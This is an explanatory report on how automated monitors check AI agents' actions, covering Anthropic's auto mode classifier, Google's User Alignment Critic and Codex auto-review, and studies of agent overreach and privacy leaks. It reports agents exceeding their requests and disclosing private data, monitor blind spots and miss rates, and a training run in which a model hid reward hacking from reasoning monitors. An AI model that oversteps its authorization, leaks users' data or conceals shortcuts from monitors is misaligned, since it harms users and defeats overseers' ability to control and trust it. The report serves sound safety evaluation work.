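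None of AP2's standard limits can express "no groceries while I'm away". Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a company that receives one it doesn't recognize must treat the check as failed, so no order would go through until the supermarket supported the new limit. The supermarket would also need the user's travel dates, which are sensitive and which it has no other reason to hold.

A lower cap reduces the loss from each mistake but may also make mistakes easier to overlook. A $58 payment to the usual supermarket stands out less on a bank statement than a $2,000 transfer, and 13 unnoticed $58 orders would cost $754. AP2's documentation recommends notifying users even when an agent is acting alone. A user who sees the notice before the supermarket packs the food may be able to cancel for free, but one who is on a flight at that point will probably have to pay.

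## Can an automated monitor tell requested actions from overreach?

No limit set in advance stopped the $58 grocery order. A scope check on a mailbox or storage account would stop even less, because nearly everything an agent could do there is within its scope. To tell overreach from requested work, a monitor has to compare each action with the user's request. A monitor is a separate model or program that reviews an agent's actions and can flag or stop them.

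The provider has a list of what is in an agent's scope, but nobody has written a list of the actions that the user's request authorizes, explicitly or by implication. For example, the scope can include emailing an expense form to everyone at the company when the request only authorizes emailing it to the finance department. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines an overeager action as one that the request does not authorize and that either changes something or reads from a place already marked as sensitive.

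A monitor that checked only for dangerous actions would miss a lot of overreach. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 simulated tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the unauthorized action did no direct harm (20.8% of runs) as when it did (17.9%). In the paper's opening example, an agent is supposed only to suggest which emails to delete, but it deletes some promotions itself. The deletions are unauthorized even though the user loses nothing of value.

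### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can review them later in version control, which records changes to code. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including operating system commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

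The review has two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it clears go ahead. For the rest, the second stage reasons through the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower, more compute-intensive reasoning runs on only a minority of them.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules in four groups. The last column of the table gives comparable household actions, which are illustrations and not part of Anthropic's rules.

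| Rule group | What it blocks in coding | Comparable household action |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Emptying the mailbox, sending a passport scan to a stranger |
| Degrade security | Disabling logs, changing the agent's own permissions | Adding a filter that hides security alerts |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an unknown source, hunting for usable credentials | Following a password-reset link to open another account |
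| Bypass review or affect others | Skipping safeguards on shared systems, changing jobs the agent didn't create | Reorganizing a folder that relatives also use |

The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

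When the classifier refuses an action, the agent keeps working. It receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic's current documentation, three refusals in a row or 20 in a session normally bring back ordinary approval prompts. The user can also look up a blocked action and let the agent retry it. To allow a blocked action in conversation, they have to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous.

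The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the reasoning so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text.

This helps with the false hotel invoice. The invoice may mislead the assistant, but it isn't part of the classifier's input. The classifier receives a request to claim back the costs of a trip and a call that would email a passport scan to an address the user never mentioned, so it can reject the call.

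But the user probably never mentioned the finance department's address either. The assistant found it on the expense form, and the classifier doesn't see tool results such as the form's contents. It therefore can't confirm that the address came from the employer, and an attacker with a similar-looking address might get past it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and accepts it in return for better resistance to injection. In its tests, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. A version that received only tool calls caught the most overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

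The classifier also checks the user's messages for limits they have stated, so it would treat Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval as a reason to block deletions. But because it rereads the conversation at each check, Anthropic warns that it can lose such an order if compaction removes the message. A "deny" rule in the settings doesn't depend on the conversation, so Anthropic recommends one for anything that must never happen.

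### Google's User Alignment Critic

Google's monitor for the Chrome agent works with less information. The agent's main model reads web pages and proposes the next action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether that action serves the user's stated goal. According to Parker, the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The page could still influence the critic indirectly by changing which action the main model proposes.

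If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the main model, which has to plan again. After repeated failures, control can return to the user. A variant of the critic checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

During the trip claim, the critic could veto a transfer on the bank's website, because filing expenses doesn't require one. It would probably struggle with the payment request to the colleague, since asking for half a taxi fare sounds like claiming back the costs of the trip. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, so it isn't clear whether the critic could catch a privacy problem such as attaching a full bank statement instead of one receipt.

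Limiting the critic to metadata keeps the contents of the user's bank page and inbox out of its input, unless the metadata repeats them. The auto mode classifier offers less privacy. It doesn't receive the inbox, but a call to send an email contains the recipient and the text, including any private details the agent copied into it.

OpenAI gives its monitor more information. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would take Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, outside its restricted environment. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look things up itself. It could in principle open the expense form and confirm the finance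 department's address, but it could also read hostile text.

| Monitor | What it receives | What it would lack in the trip claim |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode classifier | User's messages, most tool calls | The expense form that gives the finance department's address |
| User Alignment Critic | User's goal, metadata about the action | The contents of the bank page or email |
| Codex Auto-review | User's messages, tool calls, shortened tool results | Anything cut from long results, unless it looks them up |

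Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives error rates for the critic. OpenAI says its reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives, but that figure doesn't show whether the approvals were right.

### Anthropic's own error rates

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. It tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

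| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for standing access because it comes from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It's also the least certain. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage and compared designs on these cases, so the monitor may do worse on new ones.

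In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone might have asked the agent to tidy up a code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. For the trip claim, the equivalent mistake would be treating "claim back the costs" as permission to bill the colleague.

Later tests gave better results, but on different kinds of action. In August, the classifier caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands, and Willison points out that it would have allowed the other 11%. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic reports that it strengthened the classifier and the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. In another commissioned evaluation, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude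 Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher later demonstrated an attack that worked in three of five runs.

### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) found that auto mode allowed 81.0% of unauthorized actions. The paper's benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance of computer systems, many of them deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that is also running similar jobs the agent should leave alone. An answer key lists what the agent may change.

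The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unauthorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142. In 51 cases, the classifier didn't check the action because it was an edit to a file inside the project folder. In many of these, the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, so it edited the file that listed them.

The classifier reviewed the other 91 unauthorized actions and allowed 64 (70.3%), so the exemption for file edits explains only part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%.

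Most of the remaining difference between the two rates probably comes from the choice of requests. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work where someone had noticed the agent going too far. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often made the request vague. They stress that the two rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

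The result is still serious for auto mode. The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorized actions that reached it (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorized ones (32%). On these requests, blocking three actions in ten at random would have worked about as well. The classifier was more likely to block commands aimed at many targets than a precise command aimed at the wrong one. A single payment request to one colleague would be a command of the second kind.

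### Telling the monitor where the limits are

Yang and colleagues repeated the AmPermBench tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Of the unauthorized actions that reached each product's checker, the checker allowed 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex, even though Codex's checker could read tool results.

They also found a problem with the benchmark. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the user's limits, but in their broadest requests they removed the word "my" and kept the same key.

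So part of the 81% reflects missing information rather than poor judgment. The checkers are still partly at fault, since a careful human assistant would have asked whose files to delete. A better model alone wouldn't necessarily help. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger checking models, the number of misses did not fall. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second-stage review and the product treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

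It did help to state the limits briefly in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. The next table shows how the checkers judged the same actions with and without the stated limits. The "before" figures come from a second run, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Checker | Unauthorized actions allowed: before | After | Authorized actions blocked: before | After |
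|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorized action.

For the trip claim, the user could write: "Use only payments from 9 to 11 June. Claim only from my employer. Send the form only to the finance department." The instruction to claim only from the employer would give a monitor a clear reason to stop the payment request to the colleague. Without it, the monitor would have to guess what "claim back" meant, as the assistant did.

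Users can't be expected to state their limits this completely every time. Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so the improvement applies to a checker that has the whole rule. They didn't test partial or mistaken statements. They suggest asking the user when the limits are unclear, but didn't measure how often that would interrupt the work. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference may partly reflect which tasks led agents to ask.

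Once the limits are clear, a monitor misses more unauthorized actions if it can't see tool results. Yang and colleagues gave several models the same checking procedure. With limits stated, the models missed 9% of unauthorized actions without tool results and 2% with them. The effect was largest when a command contained only a job's ID number, so the models couldn't tell from the command whose job it was. In those cases, adding tool results reduced misses from 60% to 4%. A monitor would have the same difficulty with an email tool that archives "message 4812" if it had never seen the message. When the limits were not stated, adding tool results did not reduce misses overall.

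A monitor can also recognize that the user hasn't agreed to an action and allow it anyway. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user's request authorizes an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations often mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A $30 payment request might get through for the same reason.

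### How many flags are false alarms?

A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if overreach is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant takes 10,000 actions and ten are overreach. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, but that figure can't serve as the base rate here because they built each task around a known kind of overreach and counted whole runs, not single actions.

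With Anthropic's 17% miss rate, the monitor catches 83% of the ten, or about eight. With its 0.4% false alarm rate, it also flags about 40 of the 9,990 legitimate actions. That makes 48 flags, of which only one in six is right. In general, if a fraction b of actions are overreach, the monitor catches a fraction s of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is

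b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The next table varies the assumed base rate and, in the last row, removes the second stage.

| Overreach per 10,000 actions (assumed) | Monitor | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both stages | 0.8 | 40 | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | Both stages | 83 | 40 | 2 in 3 |
| 10 | First stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1 in 92 |

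With ten cases of overreach, the second stage misses about one that would otherwise be caught, but it prevents roughly 800 false alarms. This calculation uses error rates from ordinary coding by Anthropic's employees, and the rates could be quite different for vague requests or household accounts.

The number of flags also shows little about whether a monitor works. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works. If overreach is as rare as one action in 1,000, most of those blocks could have been mistakes.

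A false alarm does little harm when it goes to the agent, which can usually find another way to do the job. If all 48 flags went to the user as approval prompts, 40 would be for actions the user wanted. An assistant taking 100 actions a day would produce such a prompt about every two days, and the user would soon start approving them out of habit.

Sending refusals back to the agent also gives it more chances to get a bad action through. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier is likely to judge similar attempts alike, but the added risk is still a good reason to limit retries.

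Vorwerck reports that one of auto mode's most enthusiastic users, a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set it not to approve emails or Slack messages on its own, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he is communicating with someone else. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to supervise closely, or approve actions by hand, when money, messages or important files are involved. It also says the browser agent can't make purchases or permanently delete anything in any mode, so those protections aren't meant to depend on a monitor's guess about what the user wanted.

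### The monitor as a second holder of private data

A monitor needs at least the user's request and the recipient to check whether an email is part of the trip claim. It also needs the text of the email to detect that it names a medicine. Protecting the user's privacy in this way therefore requires the monitor to process some of the user's private information.

In auto mode, when Claude Code's own classifier checks a pending action, the action and part of the conversation are sent to another model. By default this is another Claude model, so the check usually gives no new company access to the user's data. Using an independent company's monitor would avoid relying on the agent's maker to check its own product, but that company would also receive the user's requests and drafts.

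Withholding tool results from the classifier protects it from manipulation, but other automated checks still read results such as the bank page or the hotel's email. Anthropic runs a separate probe that scans incoming results for hostile instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Google likewise protects its User Alignment Critic by withholding web pages from it, but a separate classifier checks every page the Chrome agent sees.

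Recording an agent's actions adds to the private data that a company or device holds. Chrome logs the agent's steps in the browser tab, and according to Berschadski, its browsing history labels pages the agent opened in the background. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* notes that conversations in the browser panel go into the user's history. Such records help a user find out why a colleague received a bill, but an entry showing that the agent searched for a pharmacy receipt may be sensitive.

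Companies can also use flagged sessions for research. The flagged sessions in Anthropic's August comparison of manual approval and auto mode came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. This doesn't establish when employees may read flagged sessions outside that study.

Neither Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode nor Google's two descriptions of the critic specifies how long the company keeps what the monitor receives or when staff may read it. A user would have to look for this in each company's general privacy terms. Users also need to know whether deleting a conversation deletes the monitor's copy, and whether a flag causes the company to keep the material longer.

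A monitor's false alarms could become a privacy problem. If a provider let staff read every flagged action, in the example above they would read 48, of which about eight were overreach and 40 were actions the user had wanted, possibly including a message to a doctor or a payment to a clinic.

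## What should a monitor do when an agent reads sensitive information or plans to use it?

A monitor that treats reading as possible overreach will flag far more actions than one that checks only what an agent sends. To file the trip claim, the assistant might open 40 messages and records and send a single email. People disagree about whether those 40 reads deserve any scrutiny.

### Two rules for reading

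In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) told their monitor to be suspicious only when the agent shares sensitive information externally or uses it in some other harmful way. Reading was never suspicious in itself, because the user had permitted every tool. Under this "sharing rule", the agent could open every message in the mailbox without being flagged. Under the opposite "task rule", reading anything the task doesn't call for is overreach, even if the agent doesn't share the information.

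The sharing rule suits searching because an agent often can't tell whether a message matters until it opens it. People also open the wrong messages when they search their own inboxes. The rule also reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the proper actions it checks. It would raise about one false alarm per 50 trip claims if it checked only the final email, but an average of 0.82 per claim if it checked all 41 actions. A user who receives that many will soon stop reading them.

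The monitor also needs less private information under the sharing rule than under a rule about reading. To decide whether the assistant had a reason to open a letter from a clinic, a monitor has to learn something about the letter.

Claude Code's auto mode works much like this, since it lets the agent read and search files without review. That is reasonable in a software project, where most files are code, but a mailbox contains far more private information, much of it about other people.

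The first argument for the task rule is that it gives an earlier warning. An agent can only leak what it has read, so a flag on reading comes before any harm. A flag on sending comes at the last possible moment and can miss some leaks. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address, so a monitor waiting for an outgoing email would have had nothing to check.

Other people's interests are also a reason to prefer the task rule. A friend who wrote to the user about a divorce did not agree to let an AI company's software process the message, and the user can't agree on the friend's behalf. Under the sharing rule, the friend is harmed only if the message is shared further. Many users seem to object to the reading itself, since 65% of the people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment refused to let the assistant read private messages.

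### Contextual integrity

*Contextual integrity* is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under the theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist but not with their employer. The information is the same in both cases, so marking it "secret" or "public" would not determine which flow is proper.

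The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. In the trip claim, the user sends their own hotel bill to the finance department through the assistant so that the employer can repay the cost. The table changes one parameter of that flow at a time.

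| Parameter | Proper flow | Changed flow | What is wrong with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through the assistant | The hotel, on its own initiative | Guests expect a hotel not to report their stay to an employer |
| Recipient | The finance department | The stranger's "claims desk" | The stranger has no part in repaying the trip |
| Subject | The user | A colleague whose bill is in a shared folder | The colleague has not asked the user to claim for them |
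| Type of information | The hotel bill | The full bank statement | The claim needs a few lines of it |
| Condition of transfer | The employer uses the bill to repay the user | The employer may also sell the details to a travel company | The user supplied the bill for repayment only |

An ordinary tool permission covers almost none of this. It lets the assistant send email, whatever the email contains. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, put the missing check into a formula. Let d be a piece of information in the model's context, s its source, p the purpose of the action, r the destination and f the field of the tool call that would carry it. A violation occurs when

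present(d) and generated(d, f) and not allow(s, d, p, r, f).

In words, the model could see the information and put it into the call, but the policy did not allow it to go from that source to that destination for that purpose. The function "allow" is the difficult part, because someone has to decide what it permits.

Contextual integrity can't be used to choose between the two rules for reading, because they differ over who counts as a recipient. If the assistant is only the user's tool, like a search box, opening the doctor's letter gives the information to no one new. If the assistant and the company that runs it are recipients, opening the letter already passes information to them, on the condition that it is used for the job the user set. The second view fits ChatGPT and Claude better, because the letter's text goes to the company's computers and may stay in a stored conversation. It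 is less convincing for an agent whose model runs entirely on the user's machine.

People also disagree about the norms themselves. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of agent responses and marked any that leaked sensitive information. Two people judging the same response agreed 78.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.558, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. People disagreed this often even though three AI models had all judged at least one response in each pair to be a leak. A monitor that perfectly copied one person's judgment would still disagree with another person's on about one response in five.

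### How often agents pass on what they have read

Four studies from 2026 suggest that agents often disclose what they read, at least in difficult conditions, so the sharing rule may not be safe enough.

Dong and colleagues tested a single step, in which a model had to draft a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it could see. They varied how strongly a memo pushed the model to include those details and how strictly a privacy policy forbade them. Each of five models had 24 sessions, one for each combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of policy. The lowest level of pressure had no memo, and the lowest level of policy had no privacy rule.

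Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks. Their test, AgentCIScope, has 936 of them in 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and PayPal. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate. While gathering material, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check and disclosed it to the hiring manager, who didn't need it.

The other two studies mixed necessary and sensitive information more systematically. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 office requests, each with four pieces of information that the agent had to pass on and four that it had to withhold. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrivacyBench, a benchmark of 986 sequences of four to eight tasks. New emails and calendar entries arrive between tasks, and a hidden list records who may know each sensitive fact.

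| Study | Models tested | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro; Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 20.8–75.0% of sessions |
| Guo and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5; GPT-6 Astra; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash; Grok 4.6; Kimi K3 | 32.5–94.4% of tasks |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5; Grok-3; Qwen-2.5 32B; Kimi K2; DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 15.8–50.9% of requests |
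| Staab and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro; GPT-5.4; Kimi K2; DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.5–31.9% of tasks |

These figures don't estimate how often an assistant leaks sensitive information in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked, and they worded the instructions to encourage oversharing without asking for it. Staab and colleagues placed sensitive facts beside the ones their agents needed. In both of these studies and in Fu and colleagues' study, an AI model judged what counted as a disclosure. Dong and colleagues searched for exact copies instead, but they could recover a usable tool call from only 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 24 responses. Haiku's rate of 20.8%, the lowest in that study, would be 36% if calculated from only those 14 responses.

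Newer models still leak sensitive information. In AgentCIScope, agents running on the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra leaked in 32.5% to 49.4% of tasks, and those running on Gemini, Grok and Kimi in 79.3% to 94.4%. All the agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would rarely suspect a leak. Staab and colleagues also found that 86% to 92% of leaks by ordinary agents happened on tasks the agent completed successfully.

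The leak rate also depended on the software running the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. A privacy result for a model therefore may not hold in every product that uses it.

Agents were much better at protecting information that looks secret than other personal details. Across the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested, the average leak rate was 17.1% for credit card information and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. A filter that searches outgoing messages for card numbers would cover what agents already protect best. It would miss a hotel booking that shows the user shared a room, which an agent could leak when filing a trip claim.

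An employer may be a riskier recipient than a stranger. Fu and colleagues found that agents generally disclosed less to people outside the company than to people inside it, and more to superiors than to junior staff. The study tested older models, so the pattern may have changed. If it persists, an assistant could refuse to tell a stranger about the user's medicine but still list it on a form for the finance department.

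Withholding everything would also fail, because agents have to share some information to complete their tasks. In the same study, DeepSeek R1 had the lowest violation rate, 15.8%, but conveyed only 53% of the information its tasks required. GPT-5 conveyed 93% but committed violations in 27.8% of requests. Across the tests, agents that conveyed more of what the recipient needed also tended to disclose more of what they should have withheld, although the correlation was moderate (about 0.4).

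Small risks add up when an agent has standing permission. Of the agents without a special defence, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on PrivacyBench, with no detected leak in 89.5% of tasks. If tasks were independent, it would complete six in a row without a detected leak about 51% of the time (0.895⁶). The measured rate for whole sequences was 52.9%.

Repeating the same task adds less risk than taking on different ones. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times with Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share of tasks that leaked at least once rose from 32.5% after one run to 46.0% after five. It would have reached 86% if the runs had been independent, so most leaks came from tasks that were prone to them. An assistant that overshares in one month's expense claim will probably do so again the next month.

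None of the four studies treats unnecessary reading as a violation. Staab and colleagues judge only actions that change something or reach another person, and the others consider only what the agent puts into a call or message. So the studies measure the danger the task rule is meant to prevent, but not how many false alarms the rule would cause.

### Why a general privacy instruction does little

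Telling the assistant to respect privacy made little difference when Staab and colleagues tested it with three models. The share of tasks without a leak changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell from 89.5% to 86.3%.

More precise rules worked better in the experiment by Dong and colleagues. With no visible rule, models copied private details into the call in 20 of 30 sessions. That number fell to 18 with a general instruction to minimize data, to 14 with a rule that named the four forbidden details, and to eight with the strictest rule, which also specified the purpose and destination and took priority over any memo. Yang and colleagues similarly found that monitors made far fewer mistakes once the request stated its limits.

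The three Claude models broke even the strictest rule in eight of 18 sessions, while the two DeepSeek models never broke it in 12. Six sessions per model at each level are too few to rank the companies, but the violations show that a written instruction can't replace a check on the call itself.

PrivacyFlow, the defence Staab and colleagues propose, makes the agent apply contextual integrity before it acts. It first rates how sensitive the information is. A planner then lists each piece of information the job would use, with its subject, its origin and the purpose it was collected for. The next stage simulates what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with what they already know. Another stage checks whether each flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. Finally, a judge decides whether to execute the plan, block it or consult the user.

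Simulating what a recipient could infer deals with leaks that a search for sensitive words would miss. Suppose the assistant removes the name of the medicine from the claim but leaves "specialist pharmacy, Tuesday", and the finance department already knows that the user took Tuesday afternoon off for a hospital appointment. The remaining words could still reveal the condition. PrivacyFlow first tries to leave out what the job doesn't need. If that isn't possible, it tries making the detail less precise, then masking it, and asks the user only as a last resort.

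PrivacyFlow reduced privacy failures by 53% to 80% across the six models. The share of sequences without a leak rose from 52.9% to 75.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 14.6% to 69.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini's average score for completing its tasks fell slightly, from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. The extra reasoning also made Gemini take about 3.9 times as long.

The results overstate the benefit of letting an agent consult the user. With GPT-5.4, the share of sequences with no leak and at least half the work done rose from 69.9% to 98.2% when approved consultations counted as passes. But the agent consulted a simulated user in 89.4% of tasks, and that user accepted most plans with little pushback. Real users who faced more than five privacy questions in a sequence of six tasks would probably approve many without much thought. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user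 in only 3.1% of tasks, and its pass rate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

PrivacyFlow also does not enforce the approved plan. The part of the agent that does the work receives it as guidance and can depart from it. But of 200 failures that Staab and colleagues examined, 90% came from earlier steps, either the initial sensitivity rating or the planning stage, often because the planner chose more detail than the recipient needed.

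### A plan, a draft and a completed action

A monitor should treat planned use separately from completed use, because an agent can intend to misuse information without having done so. Suppose the assistant is looking for a missing train receipt and finds an old email that contains the password for the user's account with the rail company. If it writes in its reasoning that it could sign in and download the receipt, it has stated a plan. If it then writes a tool call that would enter the password on the rail company's website, the call is only a draft until the surrounding software runs it. Once the software has run it, the action is complete and the assistant is signed in to an account the user never connected.

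A monitor should make its firm decision when the agent has drafted an action, because the draft contains the actual recipient and data, and nothing has happened yet. Dong and colleagues also separate drafts from completed actions. They count a violation when the model generates a call with forbidden data, and a disclosure only if the software then releases it. All 60 of their violations were drafts that the test software captured, so a check at that point could have stopped every one.

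Stated plans are weaker evidence. An agent may consider using the password and then decide to ask the user for the receipt instead. Blocking the agent for considering it would interrupt harmless work and might stop the agent just before it made the right choice.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent can misuse information without first stating a plan. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the two DeepSeek models copied forbidden details in 26 sessions, and none of the responses described an exception to the privacy rule. A monitor that searched the text for such admissions would have missed all 26. Privacy-conscious language doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect the information either. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) reports that half of the leaks by GPT-4, a much older model, occurred even though it had explicitly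 acknowledged the need for privacy.

An agent could also use sensitive information without copying it, for example by offering a more expensive product to someone with a high income. Dong and colleagues tested for this by changing only the customer's income across 60 calls by the DeepSeek models, and did not find it. A monitor would have trouble detecting such use from any single action, since the call would contain nothing private.

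Reading an agent's reasoning can still help a monitor a great deal. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described using one model to check the reasoning of another, o3-mini, for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. This could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, even with a weaker model as the monitor. Some current monitors, such as the auto mode classifier, don't receive the agent's reasoning, so they can't detect warning signs in it.

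The warning becomes less reliable if training penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this happened. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but the model did not cheat less. Features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

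In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This evidence comes from one small run and concerns shortcuts rather than privacy, but the same thing could happen with a privacy monitor. If a company used the monitor's flags to train its model not to write "I could use this password", the model might learn to leave out the sentence and use the password anyway. Blocking a drafted sign-in doesn't change the model, so it carries this risk only if the flags, or the text that triggered them, are then used for training.

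### When to record, ask, hold or block

A monitor's response should depend on how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The monitor can record the event and let the agent continue, ask the user, hold the action until the user or a slower check approves or rejects it, or block it.

| Stage | Little harm, or easy to undo | Serious harm, or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stated in reasoning | Continue, with at most a brief record | Record it and check the next actions more closely |
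| Drafted action | Let it run and record it, or ask if the user's wishes are unclear | Hold it and ask, or block it if nothing in the request supports it |
| Completed action | Record it and reverse it if necessary | Tell the user, stop related actions and withdraw the access |

Holding works well for expense claims, because an email to the finance department can usually wait until evening. But if the user needs a taxi in ten minutes, the monitor has to ask at once or let a low-risk booking proceed.

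Reading is hard to place in the table because it usually does little harm by itself, but nobody can undo it. The information stays in the model's context for the rest of the session. If the assistant opens the doctor's letter by mistake, a useful remedy is to finish the claim in a new session that contains only the hotel bill, the receipts and the form. The monitor should keep its record brief, such as "Opened one message from a clinic, unrelated to the task", so that the user can investigate without the record becoming a second copy of the letter. If a question to the user might appear on a shared screen, "Include a medical purchase?" is safer than one that names the medicine.

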